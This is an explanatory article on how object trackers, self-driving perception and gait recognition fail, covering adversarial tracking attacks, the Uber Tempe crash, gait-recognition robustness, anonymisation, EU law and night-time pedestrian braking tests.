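A person who wants to disappear from such a system has to defeat the tracker as well as the detector. Jia and colleagues considered attacks that hide an object only from the detector. If the tracker deletes an object after 60 consecutive frames without a detection, such an attack has to work in all 60. They therefore put the required success rate at more than 59 in 60, or 98 percent, which no published attack had reached.

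This figure is easy to misread. If an attack worked independently in 98.3 percent of frames, it would prevent detection throughout a given run of 60 frames only 36 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to work in 99.9 percent of frames. But successes tend to come in runs, as ordinary misses do, so an attack with a much lower average success rate could still prevent detection for two seconds. The figure also depends on how long the tracker keeps a lost track before deleting it. Jia and colleagues note that real systems usually keep lost tracks for less time, and they also tested a setting of five frames.

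Their own attack targeted the predicted motion. For a few frames, it made the detector drop the correct box and output another one slightly to the side. The tracker used the false box as the next position and adjusted the estimated speed. When the attack stopped, the detector's boxes were correct again, but the track had moved away and no longer overlapped them enough to match.

Manipulating three frames was enough in nearly every case, while hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25 percent of the time. Manipulating a single frame worked in 30 to 50 percent of cases at two common settings of the filter.

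With the recommended settings, the false track can last for two seconds, but the real object gets a new track after six frames, or 0.2 seconds. A car doing 55 km/h travels about 3 metres in that time. The false track is therefore the bigger danger, for example when it makes a parked car seem to pull out and causes an emergency stop.

Jia and colleagues ran the experiment seven years ago by altering pixels in recorded video, and did not test anything worn or carried in front of a camera. They used 20 hand-picked clips, all with vehicles as targets, and counted an attack as successful if the object lost its track, whether or not a car would have reacted.

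Later work has only partly closed that gap. According to *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), one physical attack of this kind works only on trackers that follow a single target, so its effect on surveillance systems and cars is still unknown. Some newer trackers detect and follow people within one network, without a separate matching step. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports that these trackers are vulnerable to attacks designed for them, although the older attacks do not work well on them.

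### Swapping two people

In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied pedestrians instead of vehicles. Their attack swaps the identities of two people who pass close to each other, so each track continues on the wrong person. They tested it on ByteTrack, which matches boxes by position, and FairMOT, which also compares appearance.

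FairMOT stores a list of numbers that describes each person's appearance, and mixes in the newest observation after every match:

$$a_t = \alpha\, a_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, f_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the stored description and $f_t$ is the one from the current frame. Blending them keeps the stored description up to date when someone turns around or walks into shade, but it also makes a wrong match harder to correct. If $\alpha$, the weight on the old description, is 0.9, then ten frames after the tracker switches to the wrong person, 65 percent of the stored description comes from that person, and the tracker becomes less and less likely to switch back.

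The table shows, in percent, how often each attack separated a person from their original track. The researchers could alter at most 20 frames per person.

| Videos | Tracker | Swapping identities | Hiding the person | Jia and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2DMOT15 | FairMOT | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 2DMOT15 | ByteTrack | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| MOT17 | FairMOT | 91 | 83 | 79 |
| MOT17 | ByteTrack | 91 | 70 | 68 |
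| MOT20 (crowds) | FairMOT | 96 | 84 | 84 |
| MOT20 (crowds) | ByteTrack | 95 | 62 | 59 |

Successful swaps took about four altered frames on average. These trackers can keep a lost track for around 30 frames, yet hiding someone for less than that usually broke the track (see the column for hiding). This is probably because Lin and colleagues only attacked people whose box overlapped another person's, so a neighbour was always available to take over the track. The 98 percent requirement therefore does not apply to crowds.

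Although FairMOT also compares appearance, an attack on the boxes alone still broke 94 percent of its tracks in the crowded videos. In one example, the appearance scores of two crossing pedestrians swapped without any attack.

These are again digital results. The attackers had full access to the networks and added separate, barely visible noise to each frame they altered. A printed garment can't change in this way, although designers have begun to optimise adversarial clothing over whole video sequences. A swap is a much bigger problem for surveillance than for driving, because a guard or a gait recognition program may follow the wrong person, while a car still has two tracks for two pedestrians.

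### The Tempe crash: a detected person without a history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had calculated. Nobody had tried to deceive the system. Besides cameras, it used eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. None of them reported a fault.

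The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it occurred. It sorted every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It used the class to assign a likely goal, so it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever the class changed.

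| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
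| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed her class, the effect was much the same as deleting her track, although the sensors had not lost her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its errors were clearly not independent, since it classified her many times in those seconds and was wrong every time for the same reason.

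The car had enough room to stop. When the software located the pedestrian in the next lane, 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. Braking within the system's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

Once the software did predict a collision, it paused for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had programmed this pause to avoid braking for false alarms. After the pause, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It also had to increase braking gradually, and reaching the permitted maximum took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Under these limits, braking without the pause would have slowed the car by only about 13 km/h, so the pause did less harm than the lost history.

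The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfectly working sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them, mainly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

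After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the newer version on the recorded sensor data, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The newer version also contained other changes, so we can't tell from Uber's test how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

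### Pedestrians mistaken for a stop sign

In Tempe, the car killed a woman whom its sensors had tracked for more than five seconds, and a detection score would hardly have shown that failure. In other cases, a model repeatedly makes an error and the car still drives normally.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested this in a driving simulator. Their pedestrians wore a print computed to make a model report a stop sign, with the aim of making the car stop without cause. Either one pedestrian wore the whole print or two wore half each, and they either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. The driving program, Simlingo, describes the scene in words and turns the description into steering and braking. An attack counted as successful only if the car stopped completely while Simlingo was reporting a stop sign. The table shows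 the number of successes in ten runs.

| Clothing | One person, standing | One person, moving | Two people, standing | Two people, moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless picture used as disguise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Computed print | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The number of false stop-sign reports did not predict whether the car would stop. When one standing pedestrian wore the print, Simlingo reported a stop sign 18 times per run on average, compared with 10 times for ordinary clothing, but the car never stopped. With two standing pedestrians, the average rose to 26, and the car still did not stop. With two moving pedestrians, the average was only 22, but the car stopped in half of the runs.

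Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that movement kept the print in view for longer, so the car slowed in several small steps before reaching the junction. A brief error has less effect because the car is still moving fast when the next correct frames arrive. Many systems also have other sensors whose readings can contradict the camera's, and some check whether detections are consistent over time.

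The evidence for the effect of movement is fairly good. Counting the runs in which only one pedestrian of the pair wore a printed half, moving pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs and standing pairs in none. The evidence for the computed print is much weaker. It stopped the car in five of ten runs and the harmless picture in three of ten, and chance could easily produce that difference. The harmless picture even led to more stop-sign reports per pedestrian report than the computed print. All these results come from one junction, one simulator and one driving program.

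The choice of program also shows that a test of the whole car can mislead. Of the 27 driving programs available to the researchers, only Simlingo stopped properly at real stop signs. The others would probably have driven past the pedestrians too, and this fault would have made them look robust in a table of attack success rates.

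## Identifying a person from silhouette and gait

A tracker can follow a person through a camera's view without identifying them. Gait recognition is meant to identify the person by comparing their walk with recordings of known people. It interests police and security companies because it can work when a face is covered, turned away or only a few pixels wide.

The computation has two stages. One program extracts a silhouette from each frame. A second program converts the series of silhouettes into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored recordings. Researchers call the stored recordings the gallery and the new recording the probe. If $f(P)$ is the list for the probe and $f(G_i)$ the list for gallery recording $i$, the program picks the recording at the smallest distance:

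$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert f(P) - f(G_i) \rVert$$

Rank-1 accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of probe recordings whose nearest match among the stored recordings (the gallery) shows the right person. In most tests, the right person is always in the gallery. Most passers-by on a street are not, but choosing the nearest match would still assign each of them an identity. A working system therefore also needs a maximum distance beyond which it reports no match.

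### From video to silhouettes

CASIA-B, a widely used collection of indoor videos of 124 people, includes silhouettes extracted by background subtraction. Newer systems mostly use neural networks that label each pixel as person or background, and some of these networks also label body parts. The program then scales every silhouette to the same height and centres it. This removes the effect of distance from the camera, but also removes information about the person's actual height.

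A silhouette contains no face, colour or printed pattern, but it does include the outline of a coat or rucksack. *MHRGait* (2026) points out that a silhouette shows walking only through changes in its contour, and that clothing, bags and extraction errors change the contour too.

### One picture for a whole walk

Han and Bhanu (2005), in *Individual Recognition Using Gait Energy Image*, reduced a walk to a single grey picture. Their program finds the walking cycle from the lower half of the silhouette, which grows and shrinks as the legs open and close. It then averages the $N$ aligned silhouettes from one or more complete cycles:

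$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} B_t(x,y)$$

$B_t(x,y)$ is 1 if the silhouette covers the pixel in frame $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over 30 frames, a pixel in the middle of the chest has the value 1, and a pixel that the lower leg covers in 12 of them has the value 0.4. The averaged image shows a bright torso above a grey, fan-shaped area where the legs moved.

Averaging also suppresses random extraction errors. If each pixel is wrong in 10 percent of frames, independently each time, the random error in a single frame has a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 30 frames it falls to

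$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.05$$

Averaging leaves a constant error, because the chest pixel averages 0.9 instead of 1. It also doesn't help with errors that repeat in every frame, such as a dark sleeve that merges with a dark wall.

The average discards the order of the frames. A pixel has the value 0.4 whether the leg covers it for 12 frames in a row or in two passes of six. The average also discards which body positions occurred together. If an arm is forward in half the frames and a leg is forward in half, the average cannot show whether they moved together or in opposition. Han and Bhanu accepted losing the order because they assumed that everyone goes through the same poses in the same order, and that people differ in timing, reach and body shape.

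A change of clothes affects the bright, unchanging areas most. *Towards Human Body-Part Learning for Model-Free Gait Recognition* (2019) recommends discarding them, although they help to identify people whose clothes stay the same. *Person Re-identification by analyzing Dynamic Variations in Gait Sequences* (2020) records more of the movement by averaging the differences between successive silhouettes. This average shows where the outline changed, but it would be almost identical if the video ran backwards.

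### Sets, sequences and joints

*GaitSet* (Chao, He and colleagues, 2018) keeps the individual frames but ignores their order. A neural network computes features from each silhouette separately. The program then combines them across frames, in the simplest version by taking the largest value of each feature. If a feature that responds to a wide stride has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in three frames, the combined value is 0.9. Shuffling the frames or repeating one does not change the combined value.

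Chao and colleagues argue that GaitSet doesn't need a walk's silhouettes in order because anyone could sort shuffled ones by looking at them. Unlike the averaged picture, a set of whole frames shows which arm and leg positions occur together. But it contains no timing, so it cannot distinguish a brisk walker from a slow one who takes the same strides. In a CASIA-B test with 50 people, GaitSet's Rank-1 accuracy was 95.0 percent for normal walking, 87.2 percent with a bag and 70.4 percent with a coat. With only seven frames, its accuracy was 82.5 percent.

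Sequence methods such as GaitGL and DeepGaitV2 use filters that cover several neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so a filter can respond to a knee that straightens quickly. These networks need more computation, and training makes them depend on evenly spaced frames.

Joint-based methods track the body's joints instead of its outline. A pose estimator, another neural network, marks the shoulders, hips, knees and other joints in each frame, and the recogniser processes their positions over time. The input resembles Johansson's point-light displays. A long coat should matter less here because it doesn't move the knees, but it may hide them from the pose estimator. *Explicit Time-Frequency Dynamics for Skeleton-Based Gait Recognition* (2026) describes this trade-off between resistance to changes of appearance and dependence on accurate joint positions. *Sketch It Out* (2026)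 adds that a few joints don't capture the detailed body shape that also helps to identify people.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on the same people in *MMGait*. They filmed 1,015 volunteers walking in ten directions, trained the networks on 300 of them and tested on the other 715. The small gallery contains only normal walks, all seen from one direction. The large gallery adds every recording of the other people, in all directions and outfits. The table gives Rank-1 accuracy in percent.

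| Method | Bag, small gallery | Bag, large gallery | New clothes, small gallery | New clothes, large gallery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GaitSet (set) | 92.7 | 79.4 | 55.7 | 29.9 |
| GaitPart (short-term changes in body strips) | 95.4 | 83.5 | 59.9 | 33.1 |
| DeepGaitV2 (sequence) | 98.9 | 94.0 | 73.7 | 47.0 |
| GPGait++ (joints) | 79.5 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 33.7 |

With the large gallery, the joint-based method lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the best silhouette method when people changed clothes instead of carrying a bag, but it was so much weaker to begin with that it still did worse. Even the best silhouette method named the wrong person more than half the time. The large gallery is a hard test because it may contain a stranger in a similar coat seen from the same direction, while the right person appears only in other clothes and from another direction. Police databases could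 well have the same problem.

Hou and colleagues also trained the DeepGaitV2 design on the full colour video. It recognised 99.2 percent of people with a bag but only 38.5 percent after a change of clothes, evidently because it had learned to recognise the clothes. Adding joints extracted from the same video to the silhouettes raised accuracy after a change of clothes from 47.0 to 52.3 percent, while adding images from an infrared camera raised it to 70.9 percent.

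### What bad video does to recognition

Most of these results come from clean recordings. In *RobustGait*, Sayera, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested six silhouette-based recognisers on deliberately degraded video. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the CASIA-B, CCPG and SUSTech1K collections. They degraded the colour video before extracting silhouettes, so the test also includes the resulting errors in silhouette extraction.

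They first compared extraction programs on undamaged video. For CASIA-B, they measured how much each program's silhouettes overlapped with the originals. The last three columns show the percentage Rank-1 accuracy of GaitBase, one of the six recognisers.

| Extraction program | Overlap with originals | Normal | Bag | Coat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2FP | 0.69 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 77.9 |
| SCHP | 0.63 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 72.8 |
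| Grounded SAM | 0.62 | 96.0 | 89.9 | 74.7 |
| CDGNet | 0.58 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 49.9 |

Accuracy for people in coats varied by 28 percentage points across the rows, although the recogniser's design was the same in each. Sayera and colleagues conclude that accuracy follows silhouette quality. That is broadly right, but overlap with the original silhouettes is a crude measure of quality, because the originals were made with old background subtraction methods and contain errors. On SUSTech1K, M2FP's silhouettes overlapped almost perfectly with the originals (0.99), but GaitBase recognised only 56.4 percent of people in changed clothes when it used them. It recognised 77.3 percent with SCHP's silhouettes, which overlapped less (0.85).

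Accuracy also fell when a recogniser trained on silhouettes from one extraction program was given silhouettes from another. An operator who updates only the extraction program could therefore make identification less accurate.

For the corruption tests, Sayera and colleagues degraded the probes and left the gallery clean. They calculated two robustness scores from the accuracy on clean video, $D_c$, and on degraded video, $D_p$, both in percent:

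$$\delta_a = 1 - \frac{D_c - D_p}{100}, \qquad \delta_r = 1 - \frac{D_c - D_p}{D_c}$$

On CASIA-B, the second level of defocus blur cut DeepGaitV2's accuracy by 53.8 points, from 86.5 to 32.7 percent. The absolute score is $1 - 0.538 = 0.462$. The relative score, which is the share of the original accuracy that remains, is $1 - 53.8/86.5 = 0.378$.

The absolute score favours recognisers that were less accurate to begin with. Under the same blur, SwinGait's accuracy fell from 75.4 to 25.7 percent. Its absolute score of 0.503 is better than DeepGaitV2's, although it recognised fewer people than DeepGaitV2 both with and without the blur. Sayera and colleagues call SwinGait the most resilient of the six recognisers, based largely on absolute scores.

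The next table shows DeepGaitV2's Rank-1 accuracy on CASIA-B, in percent, at three of the five levels.

| Corruption | Mildest | Middle | Heaviest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Random sensor noise | 72.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Defocus blur | 66.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Object in front of the person | 73.5 | 54.6 | 14.9 |
| Missing frames | 84.4 | 48.0 | 25.2 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 23.1 | 2.8 |
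| Rain | 83.4 | 25.2 | 2.3 |
| Snow | 72.1 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Low light | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.5 |

Sayera and colleagues report that blur, noise and occlusion harm recognition the most. They argue that fog, rain and snow do less harm because they reduce visibility across the whole image but leave the body's contour intact. The snow results fit this explanation, but recognition almost completely failed in the heaviest fog and rain.

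The average for environmental conditions also includes a low-light test, which darkened the edges of the image but kept the centre bright and had almost no effect. With it, DeepGaitV2 keeps 62 percent of its accuracy in environmental conditions, compared with 57 percent when objects hide part of the person. Without it, the environmental figure drops to 50 percent, making weather more harmful than occlusion. The result also depends on the dataset. On SUSTech1K, which was filmed outdoors, the heaviest fog lowered DeepGaitV2's accuracy only from 75.9 to 69.2 percent.

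The results for blur came from blurring the camera image, which can make the extraction program lose an arm or the whole person. They don't necessarily contradict *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), which reports that recognition stayed strong after the edges of finished silhouettes were blurred. The paper concludes that the networks rely on movement, but the blurred silhouettes still show broad proportions such as shoulder width, so the experiment doesn't rule out recognition by body shape.

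With missing and frozen frames, GaitSet kept 70 percent of its accuracy on CASIA-B, compared with 61 percent for DeepGaitV2 and 44 percent for GaitGL. GaitSet treats the frames as an unordered set, so a repeated frame adds nothing, but in a filter that covers several frames it has the same effect as a sudden stop. GaitPart, which uses short-term changes, also kept 70 percent, and SwinGait, which can draw on frames from the whole sequence, kept 75 percent, so a recogniser can withstand these faults without ignoring order. On CCPG, GaitSet and DeepGaitV2 both kept 61 percent.

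Accuracy falls further when the gallery recordings are also poor. When Sayera and colleagues degraded the gallery as well, DeepGaitV2 kept 37 percent of its accuracy in environmental conditions, down from 62 percent. This matters when police compare one poor street recording with another.

### Training on bad video, and what it costs

One remedy is to include degraded video in the training data. Sayera and colleagues trained recognisers with five of the corruptions and tested them on the other ten. The table shows DeepGaitV2's Rank-1 accuracy (%) on CASIA-B.

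| Degraded share of training video | Degraded test, normal | Degraded test, coat | Clean test, normal | Clean test, coat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.7 | 45.6 | 94.9 | 75.0 |
| 20% | 75.1 | 46.8 | 94.4 | 69.7 |
| 50% | 75.3 | 44.4 | 91.4 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 74.4 | 42.2 | 91.0 | 61.5 |

Sayera and colleagues describe the loss on clean video as slight, which is true for normal walking when only a small share of the training video is degraded. The loss is much larger for people in coats. When half the training video is degraded, recognition of people in coats falls by 11 points on clean video and does not improve on degraded video. A recogniser trained this way may well be better on average but worse at finding someone who has changed clothes, as a suspect is likely to do.

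A second method reduces the loss of accuracy on clean video. A fixed "teacher" network processes the clean video, and a "student" network learns to produce similar numbers from both the clean and the degraded versions. On clean video, SwinGait's accuracy for people in coats was 62.1 percent after ordinary training, 46.1 percent after training on degraded video and 57.0 percent with a teacher. But on degraded video, accuracy for people in coats was 38.3 percent with a teacher, the same as after ordinary training.

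### Altering a recording to protect the people in it

Hospitals and universities sometimes share silhouettes instead of ordinary video because they seem anonymous, but a recogniser can match the silhouettes to other recordings of the same person. *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a program that changes the silhouettes in a recording before anyone shares it.

The program moves the walk away from the person's own identity and towards that of a chosen target. Let $e_{\text{src}}$, $e_{\text{tar}}$ and $e_{\text{pro}}$ be a recogniser's lists of numbers for the original walk, the target's walk and the altered walk. Averaged over several recognisers, the program minimises

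$$\lambda_{\text{imp}}\bigl(1 - \cos(e_{\text{pro}}, e_{\text{tar}})\bigr) + \lambda_{\text{obf}}\cos(e_{\text{pro}}, e_{\text{src}})$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The weights $\lambda_{\text{imp}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{obf}}$ set the balance between making the altered figure resemble the target and making it not resemble the original person. A video-generation network keeps the figure looking like a person walking.

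Silhouettes are supposed to be black and white, but stored files contain some grey. In CASIA-B, about 2.8 percent of pixels have an intermediate value, and most recognisers accept such values. An optimiser could therefore change many pixels from 0 to 0.04, which might mislead a recogniser without visibly changing the body. Anyone trying to identify the person could undo those changes by re-binarising the file, which means setting every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white. Duan and colleagues re-binarised the altered silhouettes before testing, so only real changes of shape and movement counted.

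The tests used 120 pairs made from 15 people and two targets, and recognisers that had not been used to make the alterations. On average, Rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.2 percent to 20.0 percent with re-binarisation and 17.8 percent without it, so most of the effect did not depend on faint grey changes. In 47.5 percent of cases, the recogniser identified the person as the target.

With 50 people in the test gallery, 20 percent is still about ten times the rate expected from guessing. Re-binarisation is also a mild countermeasure. Someone trying to undo the alterations could train a recogniser on altered recordings, which would be a much harder test of the protection.

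A simpler program that changed only the contour lowered accuracy further, to 5.0 percent, but produced jagged, unnatural figures. Both programs also made the recordings less suitable for medical use. A separate program that screens for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, was right for 91.4 percent of original recordings, 74.2 percent of those altered by GaitProtector and 59.3 percent of those altered by the simpler program. Even the drop to 74.2 percent would be serious in a clinic. A recogniser may also attribute the altered walk to a real person used as the target, so Duan and colleagues recommend using volunteers or synthetic walks as targets.

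GaitProtector doesn't help a person walking past a live camera, because it changes stored pixels after the first stage has finished. It also needs about three minutes to process 30 frames, or one second of typical video. A pedestrian can change only what the camera films, such as clothes, shoes or manner of walking, and the extraction program then makes a new silhouette from every frame. Hiding from the detector is a different aim, because gait recognition would then have nobody to identify.

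### Police use and the missing error rates

Most public information about deployed gait recognition comes from the people who use or sell it. In October 2026, police in Nagpur, India, arrested a man on suspicion of attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home. According to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026), they identified him by analysing his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, and also used "AI tools" and technical data. It is unclear from the article whether software or an officer compared the walks, and an arrest doesn't show that the identification was correct.

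Watrix Technology sells gait recognition software in China. One of the researchers behind the MMGait comparison also works there, so research on accuracy is not always separate from the industry.

Courts also use gait evidence. Biometric Update's *Researchers map emotional signatures in gait as footstep biometrics gain momentum* reports that in 2025 a European court accepted gait combined with an analysis of body structure for the first time. Experts had compared walks by eye in British and Danish trials long before that, so only the particular method or combination can have been new. The same article gives an error rate of 10.77 percent for the winner of a recent competition, but that system measured footstep pressure on the floor and used no camera.

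The press report *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, 2026) says that cameras may in future use a joint-based research system. Pplware's *Adeus reconhecimento facial* reports that the system was 95.8 percent accurate on one standard dataset and 83.7 percent accurate on a harder one meant to resemble surveillance. Both figures come from the system's developers.

The closest substitute for an independent field test is Sayera and colleagues' experiment with MEVID, a collection of surveillance video of 158 people in 598 outfits, filmed by 33 cameras over 73 days. After training on part of this collection, the best recogniser ranked the right person first in 22.5 percent of cases and among the twenty closest recordings in 47 percent. A SwinGait recogniser trained only on another collection, CASIA-B, ranked the right person first in 6.3 percent. Commercial systems may do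 better because they can use more training data and combine gait with other evidence, but the public has no good way to check.

Police have the strongest case for using the software after a crime, when the time and place have already narrowed the search. Suppose it wrongly matches one stranger in a hundred to a suspect, which would be very good on current evidence. Among 20 people near the scene, it would produce a false match about once in five searches, and officers could check the match against phone records or witnesses. Even a weak clue can be useful here if the attacker covered his face and no other clue exists. In a station with 50,000 passengers a day, the same software would produce 500 false matches daily.

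The privacy objection applies even to a system that makes no errors, because better recognition would make it easier to follow people through a city without their knowledge. People can also avoid being tracked by their phone more easily than by their walk. Pplware reports that storing only joint positions would reduce the amount of identifiable video, but that the walk could still reveal who someone is with the face removed. The system's developers want strict rules on storage, access and use before it becomes widespread. Hou and colleagues' volunteers gave written consent, may ask for their data to be removed from later releases, and appear under code numbers in a collection open only to approved researchers. People who walk past a street camera have none of these protections unless the law provides them.

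### How EU law classes a person's walk

The General Data Protection Regulation classifies behavioural data as biometric when technical processing makes it possible to identify someone from it. Gait descriptors used for identification therefore belong to the same specially protected category as fingerprints. A shop or railway company may process them for this purpose only under an exception, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Police come under a separate directive, which allows such processing only when it is strictly necessary.

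The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 mentions gait when it explains biometric identification, so switching from face to gait recognition does not avoid its rules. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, with narrow exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, countering imminent threats of death or terrorism, and identifying suspects in listed serious offences. A national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance.

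The act treats searches of recordings less strictly. It classes the software as high-risk, so suppliers will have to meet requirements for accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect will generally need authorisation within 48 hours. The act makes an exception for the first identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, and a search like the one in Nagpur might well fall under it.

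## Night braking tests with reflective clothing

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking lowers the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes in the US by 27 percent overall. Kidd and Spivey note from earlier research that the crash data show no benefit on unlit roads at night, where the risk of death is highest.

The silvery strips on a safety vest send light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. The driver and the camera behind the windscreen are both close to the headlights, so both should get a bright signal from someone who would otherwise be hard to see in the dark. In 2025 and 2026, three organisations published tests of how ordinary production cars respond to reflective clothing at night. Some of the cars braked less for it or not at all, although nobody had designed the clothes to fool a detector.

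### Four outfits and three levels of street lighting

Kidd and Spivey tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, in a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers finance. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from either side. The dummy wore black clothing, black trousers with a highly reflective running jacket, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and main joints, or white clothing. The strips followed the biological-motion layout described at the start.

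The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs with high beams, in which the dummy wore black and the crosswalk was unlit. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average percentage of its speed that each car lost before reaching the dummy. Anything below 100 means that the car hit the dummy at least once.

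| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 | not tested |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 | not tested |
| Mazda | None | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 | 68 |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 | not tested |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 | not tested |
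| Subaru | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | not tested |
| Subaru | 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |

Across all 167 test runs, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. Nearly half the conditions involved reflective clothing, so these overall rates don't show how often the cars would hit pedestrians on a real street.

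Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore the strips. The Mazda did worse with the strips than with black clothing at every lighting level, since it always braked at least somewhat for black clothing. The Honda didn't brake for black clothing on the unlit road either, so the strips made its braking worse only under street lighting, where it slowed by 9 and 39 percent for black clothing and much more for white.

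The Honda never braked for the jacket. The Mazda braked harder for it than for black clothing, except under the brightest lighting.

The researchers usually stopped after two clear results in a row, so each figure in the table rests on only about four runs. One run without braking can lower a four-run average by up to 25 points, so the Honda's drop from 95 to 62 percent for white clothing as the lighting improved may be mostly due to chance. The zeros for the strips are more reliable, because each car failed in about a dozen runs, from both sides and at all three lighting levels. Kidd and Spivey tested only three cars, so they sensibly did no statistical tests, and their results don't show how common the problem is.

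The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips. According to IIHS, the car still lost more than 80 percent of its speed in that run, but this doesn't fit the other figures. The Subaru lost 98 percent of its speed on average over 53 runs. If it stopped completely in 52 of them, it lost at most about 20 percent in the other. The 82 percent in the table is probably the average of that run and several complete stops. So even the best car seems to have barely slowed for the strips once, although its record shows that a system on sale in 2023 could handle all four outfits at this speed almost every time.

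### Work clothes by day and by night

Real safety clothing usually has reflective strips on bright orange or yellow material. Kidd and Spivey thought that these strips might interfere less with detection than strips on black clothing, because more of the body would remain visible. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, tested such clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers and emergency crews wear, and met the US standard for Class 3 high-visibility clothing.

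The test used a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 models, the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at a right angle. The track was dry and flat, and dealers had calibrated the sensors on every car except the Tesla, which didn't need calibration.

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing at night, the cars avoided it in 60 percent of runs. In 2019, AAA ran the same test, using earlier versions of these models where it could, and no car avoided the dummy. The newer cars' results varied a lot, with the Camry doing best and the Malibu worst, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025).

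The work clothes did no harm in daylight. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), a fact sheet on the same tests, reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 95 percent of those runs. At night, the effect of the same clothes ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The Accord did worse with them. So a bright background behind the strips doesn't reliably solve the problem.

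The Accord's result also shows that a good rating can give a buyer little information about how clothing affects a car's braking. In an earlier night test of 23 vehicles, reported in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, the Accord received the second-best grade, "advanced", the Camry received the top grade, and the Malibu received none. The two tests therefore agree well on ordinary clothing.

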